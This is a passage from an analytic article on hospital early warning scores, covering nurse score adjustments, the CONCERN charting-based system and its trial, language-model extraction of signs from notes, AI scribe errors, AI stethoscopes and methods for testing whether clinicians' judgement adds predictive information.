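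Even so, a warning several hours before any abnormal vital sign is useful, and the question takes only a few seconds to ask. Without it, the record depends on staff writing down what families volunteer. In the interview study *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns*, the case notes of 12 seriously deteriorating patients contained only one record of a relative's concern.

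Queensland has tested a similar question in its early warning tool for children. Clinical Excellence Queensland's *Parental Escalation of Care for Kids* reports that care plans changed in 63% of cases and that 87% of parents felt involved in decisions. The changed plans show that staff took the answers seriously, but these figures don't measure whether the children did better.

### Gaming, drift and disagreement

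An adjustment field gives clinicians some control over their workload, so they may use it for reasons unrelated to risk. In *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022) watched 32 nurses on 15 Danish wards for 180 hours. In one case, the score required a call to the doctor, but the nurse lowered it by 2 because the patient was chronically ill, and did not call. The nurse was pleased that the Individual Early Warning Score had reduced such calls.

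That may have been good practice, and it is what the designers intended. But the record would look the same if a nurse had subtracted 2 points because the doctor on duty was bad-tempered.

Nurses have a motive to raise scores too. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* (Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues, 2021) reports on focus groups with 45 nurses, some of whom said that doctors took a nurse's concern less seriously than a high score. One said that when she reported a worrying patient with a score of 2, "it does not sound as dangerous as if the score was 6". Nurses liked being able to add points as a signal to colleagues. But the adjusted score then mixes an estimate of risk with a request for attention, much as in Oregon, where clinicians raised scores to get patients extra help. A separate field for concern would let nurses ask for attention without changing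 the estimate.

Drift is a gradual change in what an adjustment means. A ward that sees many high scores may come to regard them as normal. On a neurology ward in the fieldwork, several patients had high scores, and the nurse said staff were used to acute illness and not nervous about it. Other wards never adjusted a score. An orthopaedic nurse feared being held responsible if a patient got worse after having their score lowered by the nurse. Some wards added their own rules, such as requiring two experienced nurses to agree.

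Staffing can also change what an adjustment means. Langkjaer and colleagues saw busy nurses hand the scoring to students and healthcare assistants, who are less able to judge whether an adjustment is justified. *Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use* (Nadaf, Bench and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 nurses in Britain, found a similar problem with delegation. It also found that junior nurses relied too much on NEWS, while senior nurses sometimes managed deteriorating patients themselves instead of calling for help. If nurses treat adjustments the same way, junior nurses will make too few and senior nurses too many.

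There is little evidence on whether two nurses would make the same adjustment. At the Mayo Clinic, a second nurse rated 611 patient-shifts. The two nurses gave the same rating 70% of the time and agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses gave only about 2% of patients a rating of 2 or more at the start of a shift. If worry was equally rare in the double-rated shifts, two nurses rating at random would agree on whether a patient was deteriorating about 96% of the time. Romero-Brufau and colleagues don't report kappa, so we can't tell from their figures whether the nurses agreed more often than they would by chance.

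Poor agreement also uses up the time that adjustment is supposed to save. A nurse in the focus groups said colleagues have to trust one another's adjustments, because rechecking them all would be stressful.

### Rules for an adjustment field

A hospital that wants an adjustable score can avoid much of this by designing the field carefully. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
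| Calculated NEWS | 7, at 14:00 |
| Adjustment | −2 |
| Reason | Chronic lung disease; this oxygen level is normal for the patient |
| Adjusted score | 5 |
| Entered by | Ward nurse; second nurse agrees |
| Expires | At the next set of vital signs, or 16:00 if sooner |
| Concern | None |

The field should allow larger increases than reductions because, as with overrides, raising a score should be easier than lowering it. I-EWS followed this principle, but a reduction of 4 can still cancel an emergency call. It would be safer to require a second clinician's agreement for any reduction that cancels a call. Once a hospital has enough data on how patients with adjusted scores fared, it should use that data to set the limits on adjustments.

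A nurse who lowers the score should have to give a reason, naming a specific fact that the score doesn't already include. The rule for raising it should be looser. In the studies that Douw and colleagues reviewed, nurses in interviews often described knowing something was wrong without being able to explain why, but no analysis of actual worry calls listed this as a reason. Perhaps nurses feel they have to give a more respectable reason when they call. A form that requires a specific reason could therefore lead nurses to invent one or discourage them from calling, so it should accept "worried, can't say why" as an answer.

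Each adjustment needs an **expiry time**. An adjustment for pain may be out of date within an hour, while one for chronic lung disease may hold for the whole stay. The Danish control system's distinction between temporary and chronic values is a good model. Even a long-term adjustment needs a review date, because a patient with chronic lung disease can also get pneumonia.

The record should keep the calculated score, the adjustment and any concern separately. If it shows only the adjusted score of 5, the next nurse may take off another 2 points for the same lung disease. Researchers also need the calculated score to compare patients with the same one. A model trained on adjusted scores could learn one ward's habits as if they were facts about patients.

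Separate storage also makes gaming easier to spot. If many adjusted scores on a ward are exactly one point below the level that requires a call to the doctor, and most of them were entered on the night shift, the ward manager should find out why.

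## Feeding bedside observations to the model through notes, records and sensors

An adjustment field or a worry rating gives busy staff one more thing to fill in. A model can also get bedside information from what nurses and doctors already write and do, or from sensors that detect a sign directly. These methods save staff time, but the person who made the observation usually doesn't check what the model receives.

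### How CONCERN uses nurses' charting

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is an early warning score based largely on how nurses use the health record. It works like this:

1. A nurse notices a subtle change, such as paler skin or slower answers, and becomes worried.
2. The nurse checks the patient more often than the ward's rules require, adds comments beside the readings or holds back a drug.
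3. The health record stores each entry with the time.
4. Every hour, a machine-learning model processes the last 24 hours of entries and predicts whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24.
5. A green, yellow or red icon appears beside the patient's name in the list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. They can double-click it to see which factors raised the score and how it has changed.

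The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) describes a nurse who takes a patient's vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires them every six. It also describes a nurse who withholds metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is about 60 instead of the usual 90 or so. NEWS gives no points for a pulse of either 60 or 90, so it would miss the change, but CONCERN can use the withheld dose.

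The inputs below come from a version of the model that Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) described in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. The second column gives typical reasons for each action.

| Input | Why a worried nurse might produce it |
|---|---|
| Number of vital-sign measurements, and whether they came at unusual times | To keep a closer watch on the patient |
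| Comments beside a reading | To warn that the oxygen level is normal only because the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen |
| Scheduled drugs withheld, and as-needed drugs given | To respond to a change before a doctor has seen it |
| Nursing notes, and 21 topics in them, such as abnormal mental state or general concern | To describe something that has no field of its own |
| Hour, weekday, month and time since admission | None; these help the model to judge what is unusual |

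For vital signs, the model counts the entries and ignores the values. A blood pressure of 80 and one of 120 count the same.

A model that learns from doctors' orders can show doctors what they already suspect. CONCERN could do the same with nurses, but it also shows nurses' concern to doctors, who rarely read the comments in which nurses record it. A nurse shouldn't treat a red icon as independent confirmation, because the nurse's own charting may have turned it red.

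The developers often say that CONCERN predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. This figure comes from comparing likelihood ratios. A red icon was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high NEWS was about an event 6 hours later. The figure doesn't mean that the icon turned red 42 hours before NEWS rose in a typical patient. The events also included rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, which a worried nurse can help bring about.

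### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) tested the system in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units to show the icon or not. The units were at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States. Each health system took part for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. Both groups had the same rules for calling for help.

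The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. The table includes only the first adverse event in each stay. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur among patients still being followed, so 0.644 means a 35.6% lower rate.

| First event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
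| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |

Before adjustment, there were about 5.5 deaths per 1,000 stays with CONCERN and 9.5 without it. This is a remarkably large effect for an icon that interrupts nobody and comes with no instructions. The 24.9% rise in transfers to intensive care could be a good sign if doctors were moving patients while treatment could still help them.

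### Which deaths the trial counted

The 181 and 265 deaths include only the patients whose first event was death, because follow-up stopped at the first event. A patient who developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday was counted as a case of sepsis and not as a death. The published figures confirm this, since in each group the four kinds of first event and the patients discharged alive without one add up exactly to the total number of stays.

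CONCERN may therefore have caused some deaths to go uncounted. If more patients went to intensive care and died there, fewer deaths would be counted as a first event even if nobody lived longer.

The extra transfers are too few to explain the lower number of deaths. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfer patients had died, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths.

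A bigger uncertainty is what happened to patients whose follow-up stopped at a non-fatal event. These patients, 2,089 in the CONCERN group and 2,083 in usual care, were much more likely to die than the average patient. If 10% of those in usual care died later, about 18% of those in the CONCERN group would have had to die to cancel the benefit.

That seems unlikely, and a follow-up study provides evidence against it. In *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, Lee, Cato and colleagues analysed 1,013 stays from the trial that included an unanticipated transfer to intensive care. Patients from wards with CONCERN were less likely to die in hospital than those from other wards. This may not be because CONCERN saved lives, since doctors who transfer patients earlier will also transfer some who are less ill. But the result makes it harder to argue that the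 deaths had simply moved to intensive care. A count of all deaths in each group would be better evidence than either calculation.

The results also call for caution because the trial excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any adverse event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders earlier, more dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group. By chance, the usual-care group also had 12 intensive care units to CONCERN's 9, and its patients had slightly more coexisting illnesses. Adjusting for both differences barely changed the hazard ratio for death.

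The estimated reduction in length of stay is now smaller than first reported. The preprint reported an 11.2% reduction, although its own adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to 8.6%. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) took account of a later correction in their review, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, and give the ratio as 0.96, a 4% reduction. They still describe the risk of death as lower with CONCERN. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page still gives 11.2%.

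The effect on deaths is probably real but may well be smaller than 35.6%. Columbia University lists a study, co-written by the two leaders of the CONCERN project, that reproduced the modelling approach with data from 208 American hospitals. This supports the prediction but not the benefit to patients. The developers are now extending the system to more hospitals, but without random assignment, so these projects can't replace a second trial.

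### What happens when charting changes

CONCERN relies on worried nurses doing more than the rules require, so it could fail if the rules change. Suppose a ward requires vital signs every six hours and a worried nurse takes them every two, producing six sets in 12 hours instead of two. If the hospital then requires two-hourly checks after every operation, all surgical patients will have six sets, and the model may treat them all as worrying. If it learns the new pattern instead, a worried nurse will have to do even more for the model to detect the concern.

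New equipment can have the same effect. In *The Effect of Continuous Versus Periodic Vital Sign Monitoring on Disease Severity* (2023), nurses recorded extra sets of vital signs more often after their wards introduced continuous monitors, and the sets were more complete. Patients were no less ill than before when they reached intensive care. More charting therefore doesn't always mean nurses are more worried. Short staffing could produce the opposite error, because a nurse with too many patients may be very worried about one but have no time to chart.

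Nurses may also learn that charting can change the icon's colour. A nurse who can't get a doctor to come could take extra readings until it turns red. This would be harder to spot than points added in an adjustment field, because every entry would be a real measurement. The extra readings might even help the patient, but the icon would then reflect how much the nurse wanted help as well as how likely the patient was to deteriorate.

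The developers expected some of this and originally planned to update the model every three months in case nurses charted differently once a score depended on their charting. They checked its performance at the first health system, decided it needed no update and used the same version throughout. That is reassuring about one year of use at each site. The system also checks that the volume of each kind of data matches past levels, which should catch a sudden change across a hospital but could miss a gradual one on a single ward.

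A small study from China supports using nursing records to predict risk. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes*, studied 438 patients who had a procedure to open a blocked artery after a heart attack. Each extra nursing record per day was associated with 29% higher odds of a bad outcome, and adding nursing records to ordinary risk factors raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.76. Sicker patients had more records because they needed closer watching, not because the records harmed them. Telling nurses to chart less would therefore lower patients' predicted risk without making them safer.

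### Extracting signs from notes

A language model can use the content of a note as well as the fact that someone wrote it. COMPOSER-LLM, the version of COMPOSER with a language model, does this for patients whose ordinary score is between 0.5 and 0.75. Shashikumar and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Software divides the patient's notes into overlapping passages and, for each sign on a list of about 50, retrieves the five most relevant.
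2. The language model answers yes or no to whether the sign is present, with a short justification. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
3. A calculator uses the signs marked "yes" to estimate the likelihood of severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
4. The alarm goes off if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model also answers "yes" to a suspicion of bacterial infection.

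The third step applies Bayes' rule to several findings. It multiplies how common each disease is by how often patients with that disease have each sign. It treats the signs as independent, so it counts fever and raised inflammatory markers as separate evidence even though they often have the same cause.

Comparing sepsis with other diagnoses seems to help. A simpler version that looked only for signs of sepsis had a positive predictive value of 31.9%, compared with 52.9% for the full version. In the later test on live data, the system ran silently, without showing nurses its alerts, so that test can't show whether patients would benefit.

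These figures probably overstate the full version's accuracy. The researchers counted an alert as correct if a patient with sepsis had it ranked anywhere in the top five, but counted an alert as false only if sepsis ranked first in a patient without it. If sepsis ranked third in a patient who turned out to have heart failure, the alarm could sound on the ward without counting as a false alarm in the study.

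### When the note doesn't mention a sign

The language model can answer only yes or no, so it has no separate answer for a sign that the notes never mention. "Not confused" and no comment about confusion both become "no". The calculator then ignores every "no", so a careful normal examination has the same effect as no examination.

Suppose half of patients with sepsis are confused, compared with a tenth of those with some other condition. If a doctor has checked and found no confusion, the calculator should multiply the likelihood of sepsis by 0.5 and the likelihood of the other condition by 0.9. If nobody has checked, it should leave both unchanged. COMPOSER-LLM leaves both unchanged in either case, so it discards evidence against sepsis.

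The rule about suspected infection can cause a more serious error. If nothing in the notes suggests a bacterial infection, the language model will probably answer "no", and a patient with a score of 0.6 will not trigger an alarm. That patient may have an infection that everyone has missed, which is when an alarm would be most useful.

Allowing a third answer, "not mentioned", would help with both problems. The calculator could count the signs that a clinician had looked for and not found, and the system could prompt a nurse to check for an important sign that nobody had mentioned. The system would also need a better list, because the current one includes confusion, under "altered mental status", but not mottled skin or a dialysis catheter, and many of its other items are laboratory results.

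Reading the notes accurately is becoming a smaller part of the problem. Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025), in *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, used language models to extract signs and symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infection. The models were about as accurate as physicians reading the same records. But accuracy here means agreement with the note, which may omit or misstate the patient's signs and symptoms.

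### AI scribes and examinations that nobody did

AI scribes, which use language models, increasingly draft clinical notes from recorded conversations between clinician and patient. The clinician then checks and signs the note. The draft may include a finding that nobody examined for, or leave out one that the clinician saw but never said aloud.

*One note in three* (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 British and American consultations, some of them scripted. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified error. The errors were concentrated in a few areas, including allergies and medications. In telephone consultations, where no physical examination was possible, the scribes sometimes recorded the patient's account as examination findings.

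The auditors used AI models to find errors and two more to try to refute each one, and kept only the 618 that withstood this check. This should have removed many false positives, but the models may have missed omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges are better at checking what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. Omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in the audit, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. However, 15.4% of notes had an omission, close to the 18% in the one other study that counted this way, so much of the disagreement may come from how researchers count.

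In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), all six products tested in primary care left something out at least once. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) reviews a comparison of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe's notes were about as good as a human scribe's for adults but worse for children. This may be because doctors learn a lot about small children by watching them, and a microphone can't record what the doctor sees.

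*Beyond human ears* points out that a scribe that relies on audio can't record body language or visible distress, which a human scribe in the room might notice. If a doctor silently looks at a patient's knees and sees mottling, the recording contains no evidence of it, so an omission of this kind isn't really the scribe's mistake.

### How an error in a note changes a score

A hypothetical patient has a 15% risk of sepsis at a hospital that starts treatment at 10%. The doctor speaks to the patient by video and doesn't see the legs. The patient mentions that their skin "looks fine", and the scribe writes "skin normal on examination". The doctor signs the note without noticing the error. A language model then extracts "no mottling", and the system applies the likelihood ratio of 0.56 from the earlier example. This lowers the patient's calculated risk to 9%, below the treatment threshold, even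 though the doctor never examined the skin.

An invented abnormal finding raises the estimated risk instead. Recording mottling that nobody saw would multiply the odds by 5 and raise the same patient's estimated risk to 47%. This mistake is easier to catch than an invented normal finding, which nobody has an obvious reason to check, because somebody will probably look at the skin before treating.

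COMPOSER-LLM would not make the first mistake, because its calculator ignores absent signs. A system that used normal findings properly would benefit more from accurate notes, but inaccurate notes would also be more likely to cause errors.

The error can also affect later patients if the hospital trains a new model on these notes. In the earlier example, nurses saw mottling in 50% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. Suppose that nobody looks at the skin of half the patients in each group, and the scribe writes "normal" for every unexamined patient. Mottling will then appear in the notes of 25% of patients with sepsis and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio for mottling is still 5, but the ratio for normal skin changes from 0.56 to 0.79. The new model will therefore give far too little weight to a normal finding when someone has actually examined the skin.

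A signature is weak protection, because a clinician checking a fluent note is likely to notice what looks wrong and to pass over a routine normal finding. *For the record* (2026), a review of these tools, warns that well-written AI notes can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment. Three habits would help more:

- Clinicians should say their findings aloud, including normal ones: "I'm looking at your knees, and the skin isn't mottled."
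- Scribes should leave the physical examination blank after a telephone call and mark anything the patient reported as the patient's account.
- Risk models should use an examination finding from a scribe's note only if the clinician has confirmed that finding separately.

Doctors may not want to say "this looks like a tumour" aloud in front of a patient before they are sure, so some findings will still need typing.

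### AI stethoscopes

Some devices record a clinical sign directly, so no one has to write it in a note. The largest test of an AI stethoscope is the TRICORDER trial, which researchers at Imperial College London reported in 2025. The stethoscope records heart sounds and a brief electrocardiogram, and algorithms analyse both for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. The researchers randomly assigned 96 general practices in London to receive the devices and 109 to continue usual care.

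Over the next year, doctors diagnosed heart failure about twice as often in the roughly 12,000 patients examined with the device as in similar patients at the other practices. They diagnosed atrial fibrillation about three times as often and valve disease nearly twice as often. But when the researchers compared all patients at the two randomised groups of practices, the practices with the device did not detect significantly more heart failure.

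The difference has two likely causes. Doctors chose which patients to examine with the device, and they probably chose people they already suspected of having heart disease. Also, after a year, about 70% of practices had stopped using it or used it only occasionally. So the trial shows that giving practices the stethoscope wasn't enough to improve detection, but it doesn't show how much a practice would gain from using it regularly.

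False alarms were also common. Further tests showed that about two thirds of the patients the device flagged for possible heart failure did not have it. That many false alarms may be acceptable when the next step is a blood test, but a flag would be a poor reason to start treatment or to record heart failure as a fact for another model to use.

Someone still has to decide to use the stethoscope and put it in the right place, and the algorithm gets no data if nobody does. The stethoscope makes interpretation more consistent, which could help with chest sounds because examiners often disagree about them. But a poor recording can still cause the algorithm to misinterpret the sounds.

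### Cameras and continuous monitors

Cameras could fill some of the gaps that audio leaves. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that used both video and sound to record simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, about 2%. Ten of these were omissions and 36 were incorrect entries, including several wrong dates of birth and drug names. One incorrect entry listed no known allergies for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

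Reading a label on a box of tablets is much easier than judging whether someone looks ill, so the label-reading study is weak evidence about examination findings. The Copenhagen model that estimates the risk of death from a photograph of the face is more relevant. Neither study shows that a camera on a ward improves treatment. Lighting and skin colour also affect camera images, and a model trained mainly on pale skin could repeat the mistakes people make when they look for mottling or cyanosis on dark skin.

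Wearable monitors already track some signs continuously, mainly pulse, breathing and oxygen. They help most with changes between rounds, but they only measure the same signs more often, as BioButton did at UC Davis.

Several parts of an examination remain outside these devices:

- Touch: whether the belly is rigid, the knees are cold or a swollen leg is tender.
- Smell, such as that of an infected wound.
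- Anything under clothes, blankets or dressings, until someone moves them.
- Signs that appear only when the examiner does something, such as pain when a patient coughs or dizziness when they stand.
- The choice of where to look next.

The last of these may be the hardest to replace. A camera with a clear view could easily have recognised the dialysis catheter in Henderson, but someone would first have had to uncover it or tell the system that it mattered. The Microsoft exercise showed that language models are getting better at choosing which examination to request. A model might soon prompt a nurse to look below the collarbone, but the nurse would still have to carry out the examination.

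### Trials of ward surveillance as a whole

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems for spotting deterioration outside intensive care and grouped the systems into three types. Rule-based alerts apply fixed criteria or points, as NEWS does. Predictive models use weights fitted to past patients' data. Continuous monitors collect vital signs all the time.

Their network meta-analysis combined the trials of each type against standard care and used those results to compare the types with one another. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers than with standard care.

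| Type of system | Death: odds ratio (95% interval) | Transfer to intensive care: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alerts | 0.91 (0.35–2.30) | 1.20 (0.56–2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61–2.31) | 0.95 (0.58–1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36–1.29) | 0.70 (0.37–1.28) |

Every interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, and the reviewers had very low confidence in all of the comparisons. Continuous monitoring looks best, but a separate pooled analysis of 927 patients in the same review found a risk ratio for death of 0.98, almost no difference. The reviewers estimated that a reliable answer would need more than 8,000 patients.

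The trials also had practical problems that enrolling more patients wouldn't fix. In CoMET, which tested a display of AI risk estimates, staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the display. This was reasonable for the patients, but it spoiled the comparison with the other beds. In two trials of continuous monitoring, many patients did not get the monitoring they were assigned.

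CONCERN is not in the table. Yin and colleagues left it out of the main analysis because the trial mixed ordinary wards with intensive care units and reported hazard ratios. The omission matters because CONCERN had more than four times as many hospital stays as all six trials in the mortality comparison combined. If its result is right, CONCERN did much better than the average for predictive models, although the two measures aren't directly comparable.

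One explanation is that nurses' charting contains early information that vital signs and laboratory results lack. Another is that the icon worked because the whole team saw it every time they logged in, and a different model behind it would have worked as well. Yin and colleagues stress that a system's effect depends on how staff receive and respond to a warning, as well as on the algorithm. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same icon on every ward and randomly assigning each ward to a model with or without the nurses' charting.

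## Testing whether examiners add information, and for which patients

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same risk. If the clinicians who examined them can tell which ones will do badly, they know something that the model does not use. Otherwise, the examinations added nothing to the prediction, however thorough they were. A hospital can run this test on its own patients, and the result may differ between low-risk and high-risk patients.

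### An example with 100 patients

In this invented group, the model estimates a 20% risk for every patient, and 20 patients do badly. The clinician admits 50 of the group and sends the rest home.

| | Did badly | Did well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Sent home | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The clinician admitted 16 of the 20 patients who did badly, compared with about 10 expected from choosing at random. Luck would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 200 tries. With only 50 patients in the same proportions, it would do so about once in 14, which would be weak evidence.

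The covariance measures how closely the clinician's decision and the outcome go together. It is the share of patients who were admitted and did badly, minus the share expected if admission and outcome were unrelated: 0.16 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. A covariance of zero would mean that the decisions carried no information about the outcome.

Mean squared error can measure how much knowing the decision improves the prediction. It is the average, over all patients, of the squared difference between the outcome (1 if the patient did badly, 0 if not) and the predicted risk. Predicting a 20% risk for everyone gives an error of 0.16. Predicting the actual rates in the table, 32% for admitted patients and 8% for the others, reduces the error to 0.1456.

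The test measures only whether a clinician can separate patients whom the model has placed together, not whether the clinician or the model predicts better overall. A clinician can therefore pass despite being much less accurate than the model.

The test also works reasonably well when the clinician has already seen the score, because all the patients in the group have the same score and knowing it can't help the clinician tell them apart. But seeing the score may pull the clinician's estimates towards a single number and hide a difference the clinician noticed, so it is still better to collect the estimates before showing the score.

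### Patients whom no available model can separate

A clinician who passes this test may only have shown that the score is poor, since a better model with the same data might separate the patients just as well. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the clinician with a whole class of models, such as every decision tree up to a certain size.

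They call a group of patients indistinguishable if no model in the class can do much to separate them by risk. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded inputs and f(X) a model's prediction. Within the group, every model in the class must satisfy:

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

Here α is a small tolerance. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the class of models that the hospital could realistically use.
2. Divide past patients into groups that are indistinguishable to every model in that class.
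3. Within each group, fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the clinician's judgement.
4. For a new patient, find the right group and use its line.

If the clinician's judgement is uninformative in a group, the line for that group is flat, and the method assigns every patient there the group's average risk. It therefore uses the judgement only in groups where it has been informative.

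Alur and colleagues prove that, in every group, the line's squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least 4 × Cov(Y, judgement)² − 2α. Fitting a line lowers the squared error by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the judgement. In the example, that is 0.06² / 0.25 = 0.0144, the fall from 0.16 to 0.1456. A judgement on a scale from 0 to 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, reached when half the patients get 0 and half get 1, so the fall is always at least 4 times the squared covariance.

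The 2α term is needed because patients within a group are not perfectly indistinguishable. A model in the class might predict outcomes slightly better than the group's average risk does, but a covariance of at most α limits its advantage to 2α.

The proof assumes that the hospital knows the true covariance. With 15 patients in a group, the fitted line may be mostly noise and do worse than the average. The class of models matters too, because clinicians who add information to small decision trees might add none to a large neural network.

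### The bleeding study

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system with acute bleeding from the stomach or bowel. The emergency physician had to decide whether to admit each patient, a decision for which guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The score runs from 0 to 23 and is based on blood urea, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. Patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home.

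A bad outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of going home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome, and physicians admitted 86% of all patients.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
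| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

The researchers stress that the score makes more correct decisions overall, which is true at every cut-off here except 0. But that comparison weighs a needless admission the same as sending home someone who is bleeding to death. When both had 99% sensitivity, the physicians had slightly better specificity than the score.

The researchers then used three methods to look for information in the physicians' decisions. The strictest compared only patients with identical values for all nine inputs. This split 2,893 patients into 669 groups of about four patients on average. The physicians seemed to add information overall, but the groups were too small to show for which patients. Testing 669 groups at the usual 5% level would also produce about 33 false positives.

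Grouping patients by total score gave clearer results. Physicians' decisions still predicted bad outcomes at most values of the score, including those on either side of the cut-off for sending people home.

For the third comparison, the researchers used decision trees with up to three levels of questions about any of the nine inputs or the score itself. This produced seven groups of patients. Among the 724 patients they kept aside for testing, the physicians' decisions still carried information within some groups.

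Adding the physicians' decisions had a small effect on overall accuracy. It lowered the squared error in those 724 patients from 0.1442 (95% confidence interval 0.1278 to 0.1609) to 0.1362 (0.1211 to 0.1541), which was not a significant improvement. The intervals overlap heavily, but a paired test might have been more sensitive because both predictions were for the same patients.

One reason may be that admission is a crude record of what a physician thinks. Suppose a clinician admits 90 of the 100 patients in the earlier example, including all 20 who do badly. This is the best possible result for anyone who admits 90, yet the squared error falls only from 0.16 to 0.156. In the bleeding study, physicians admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions did not show which of those patients worried them most, as written probabilities would have.

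### Which decisions to leave to the physician

A hospital could also use the seven groups to decide when to rely on the physician. In each group, it could admit everyone, send everyone home or let the physician decide, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules. Alur and colleagues highlight two of them.

| Rule | Decisions automated | Patients with a bad outcome admitted | Other patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
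| Physician decides for everyone | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Automatic admission in the highest-risk group | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Physician decides in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Automatically admitting the highest-risk group would not have changed any patient's treatment, because physicians had admitted all of them anyway. It might protect a future patient whom a tired physician would have sent home.

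The rule that automates 86% of decisions leaves physicians only the fourth of the seven groups, near the middle of the risk range, where their decisions added most. Its sensitivity is 97.4%, below the 99% recommended in guidelines. Compared with leaving every decision to physicians, it would avoid about 136 needless admissions per 1,000 patients but send home about 10 more patients who go on to have a bad outcome. The rule is therefore better only if sending home one such patient does less harm than about 14 needless admissions, and many doctors and patients would disagree that it does.

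These figures are also probably a little too favorable. The researchers compared 2,187 rules on the same 724 patients whose results they report, so the rule that looked best did so partly by luck.

### What the physicians may have known

The bleeding study shows only that the physicians had information beyond the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, not that they got it by examining patients. The score leaves out age, for example, which is in every patient's file. It also puts all haemoglobin levels below 10 grams per decilitre in one band, so a patient at 9.8 gets the same points as one at 5. A physician could pass the test by reading the age and the exact haemoglobin, without ever looking at the patient.

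The claim in the paper's abstract that no predictive algorithm could replicate the signal in physicians' judgements is too strong, because the evidence covers only algorithms with those nine inputs. A fairer comparison would be with a good model that used everything in the electronic health record by the time of the decision. If physicians still added information to that model's predictions, they would be much more likely to have got it at the bedside or from the patient's own account.

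The information people add can even be in the model's own data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, applied the same method to chest X-rays. The models were more accurate than people on average, but human judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, a group the researchers could identify in advance. People may have noticed something in the images that the models had failed to learn, which would be useful but wouldn't be evidence for examining patients.

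### When the decision changes the outcome

Selective labels are a more serious problem, because they can make a clinician's judgment look informative when it isn't, or uninformative when it is. In the bleeding study, an urgent procedure counted as a bad outcome if it happened in hospital. Suppose a physician sees two patients with the same bleeding ulcer and admits only one. A specialist treats that patient's ulcer, which is recorded as a bad outcome. The other patient goes home and the ulcer heals by itself, so the record shows a good outcome. The physician appears to have told the patients apart, but the recorded outcomes differ only because one was admitted and treated.

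In the example of 100 patients, suppose six of those sent home had unrecorded bleeds that would have led to a procedure in hospital. The true rates are then 16 of 50 among admitted patients and 10 of 50 among those sent home. The covariance falls from 0.06 to 0.03, and the improvement in squared error shrinks by three quarters, from 0.0144 to 0.0036. If 12 bleeds went unrecorded, the two groups would have the same rate and the clinician would have added no information.

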